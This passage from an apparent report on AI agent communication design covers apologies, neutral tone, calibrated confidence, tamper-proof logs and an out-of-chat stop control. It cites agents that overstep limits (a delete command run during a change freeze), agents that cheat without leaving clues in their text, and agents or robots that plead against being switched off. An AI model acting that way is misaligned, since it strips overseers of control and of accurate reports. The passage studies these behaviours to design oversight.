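Experiments support separating explanation from regret only indirectly. Ashktorab and colleagues found that people generally preferred explanatory apologies, which favours a factual report. The exception was sexist advice, which suggests that a bare report could seem cold when a failure has insulted someone. A company that separates explanation from regret may also lose some of the recovery in trust that followed the robot scout's combined apology. Whether people assign blame more accurately after a separate report is untested.

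### A neutral register for high-stakes work

Agents could also avoid emotional language throughout a task, not only after failures. The case for this depends on what the user needs. In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci gave the same three requests to two versions of GPT-5.2, one instructed to be warm and the other to be neutral and procedural.

In one request, someone with suicidal thoughts asked the chatbot to stay with them. The warm version replied "I can stay with you in this conversation", which could encourage the person to keep talking but might also imply a continuing relationship that the system can't provide. In another, a person who might have dementia told the chatbot that it sounded like their daughter. Both versions denied being the daughter, but a confused person might take in the warmth and miss the correction. In the last, a person asked for help with a rejected application,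 and the warm version said it was sorry. If a government department had rejected the application and used this chatbot to respond, the department would be expressing sympathy over its own decision.

Branch and Covaci conclude that a warm style is suitable when the system can meet the expectations this style creates. They did not test how users reacted, but they cite an experiment with a vaccination chatbot. The chatbot's empathic wording was meant to support users' sense of autonomy, yet it reduced that sense when the chatbot more often failed to answer their questions.

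Other evidence supports a neutral tone where the main risk is a wrong answer. Warmth can raise trust even in an incompetent chatbot, and training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate. But neutral language can also mislead. Rathi and colleagues found that people rely heavily on plain replies without hedges, so an agent that stops sounding sorry or eager may start to sound sure of its answers.

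Procedural replies would mainly harm distressed users, who may find them dismissive and leave before they reach help. Branch and Covaci suggest a compromise for crises, in which the chatbot briefly acknowledges the person's feelings, gives clear steps for reaching human help, and promises no companionship. Neutral writing would probably do little harm when an agent edits records or moves money. No one has tested whether overseers notice more of an agent's faults when it writes neutrally.

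### Confidence only where someone has measured it

An agent with a neutral manner still has to convey doubt. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. To follow this ranking, a model must be able to estimate which of its answers are likely to be right, and tests of stated confidence show that this ability varies greatly between models and tasks.

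Developers could therefore let an agent state a level of confidence only for kinds of task on which they have checked its accuracy. Elsewhere it would write that nobody has measured its accuracy. Checking takes a fair number of answers. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence and really is right 90% of the time. The table shows how far the share of right answers in a sample could easily stray from 90% by chance:

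| Answers checked | Likely error in the measured accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13 |
| 100 | 6 |
| 400 | 3 |

With only 20 answers, a developer could not reliably tell this agent from one that is right 80% of the time. The method therefore suits frequent tasks such as matching invoices better than rare ones such as restoring a damaged database, where a mistake may matter more. Developers would also have to repeat the check after changing the model or its instructions.

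Steyvers and colleagues provide some support, since people judged more accurately whether a model's answers were right when its wording matched its internal probabilities. Hedging would still have drawbacks, such as leading users to reject some right answers. No one has tested the notice telling users that an agent's accuracy hasn't been measured, and users might learn to ignore it if it appeared on most replies.

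### Logs before the model's own account

People who investigate a failure could read a log of the agent's actions before they read its explanation. The log would have to come from software that the agent can't edit. A reviewer who first sees that the agent ran a delete command during a freeze on changes can then ask whether "I panicked" explains anything. If the reviewer reads the explanation first, it may determine which parts of the log they look at.

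Logs are worth consulting because a model's own text may not reveal its faults. In *BAITBENCH*, cheating agents often left no clue in their text, and even a model trained to confess cannot report faults it has not detected.

The evidence for reading the log first is weaker. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people without an AI did better than those who saw one that never expressed doubt, which supports forming a judgment independently. But in the study by Colombatto and colleagues, people answered before seeing the chatbot's advice and still often switched to it. Reading the log first might therefore weaken the influence of an agent's account without removing it. No experiment described here varied whether reviewers saw the log or the emotional explanation first, so this proposal is also untested.

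Reading an agent's log takes time and expertise. A day's work can produce thousands of entries, and the shop owner may not be able to read any of them. A simple program could list the files and records that changed, with the time of each change. The list would be less complete than the log but would not depend on the agent's description. For minor failures, even checking the list may take more effort than the failure deserves.

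### A stop control outside the conversation

If an agent can reply before it stops, it can plead or argue. A control outside the chat would halt the agent before delivering any message from it. Overseers could then read its objections without losing more orders in the meantime.

This proposal has the most direct experimental support. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, almost everyone switched off a silent robot, but a plea led some people to leave it on. A control that holds back messages would put every user in nearly the same position as the people with a silent robot. It could not undo an attachment formed over months, like the one some users had to GPT-4o. Nobody has tested such a control with a language-model agent that is doing damage.

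China's measures already forbid AI companions from obstructing a user's exit by continuing to talk, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a means of stopping high-risk systems. In his interview with 法治日报, Zhang recommends a physical emergency stop for companion robots. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude express disagreement but not resist being shut down, which is compatible with a control that stops Claude before it voices disagreement.

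The main drawback is that an objection may be correct. If an agent is halfway through moving records from one database to another, an abrupt stop could leave some of them in neither. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the agent work in small, reversible steps, and by showing a factual warning beside the control, such as "Transfer 60% complete; stopping now will restore the original records". Ordinary software should generate the warning from the state of the task, so that the agent can't exaggerate it. But the engineers would have to anticipate each danger, and sometimes only the agent might have detected it.
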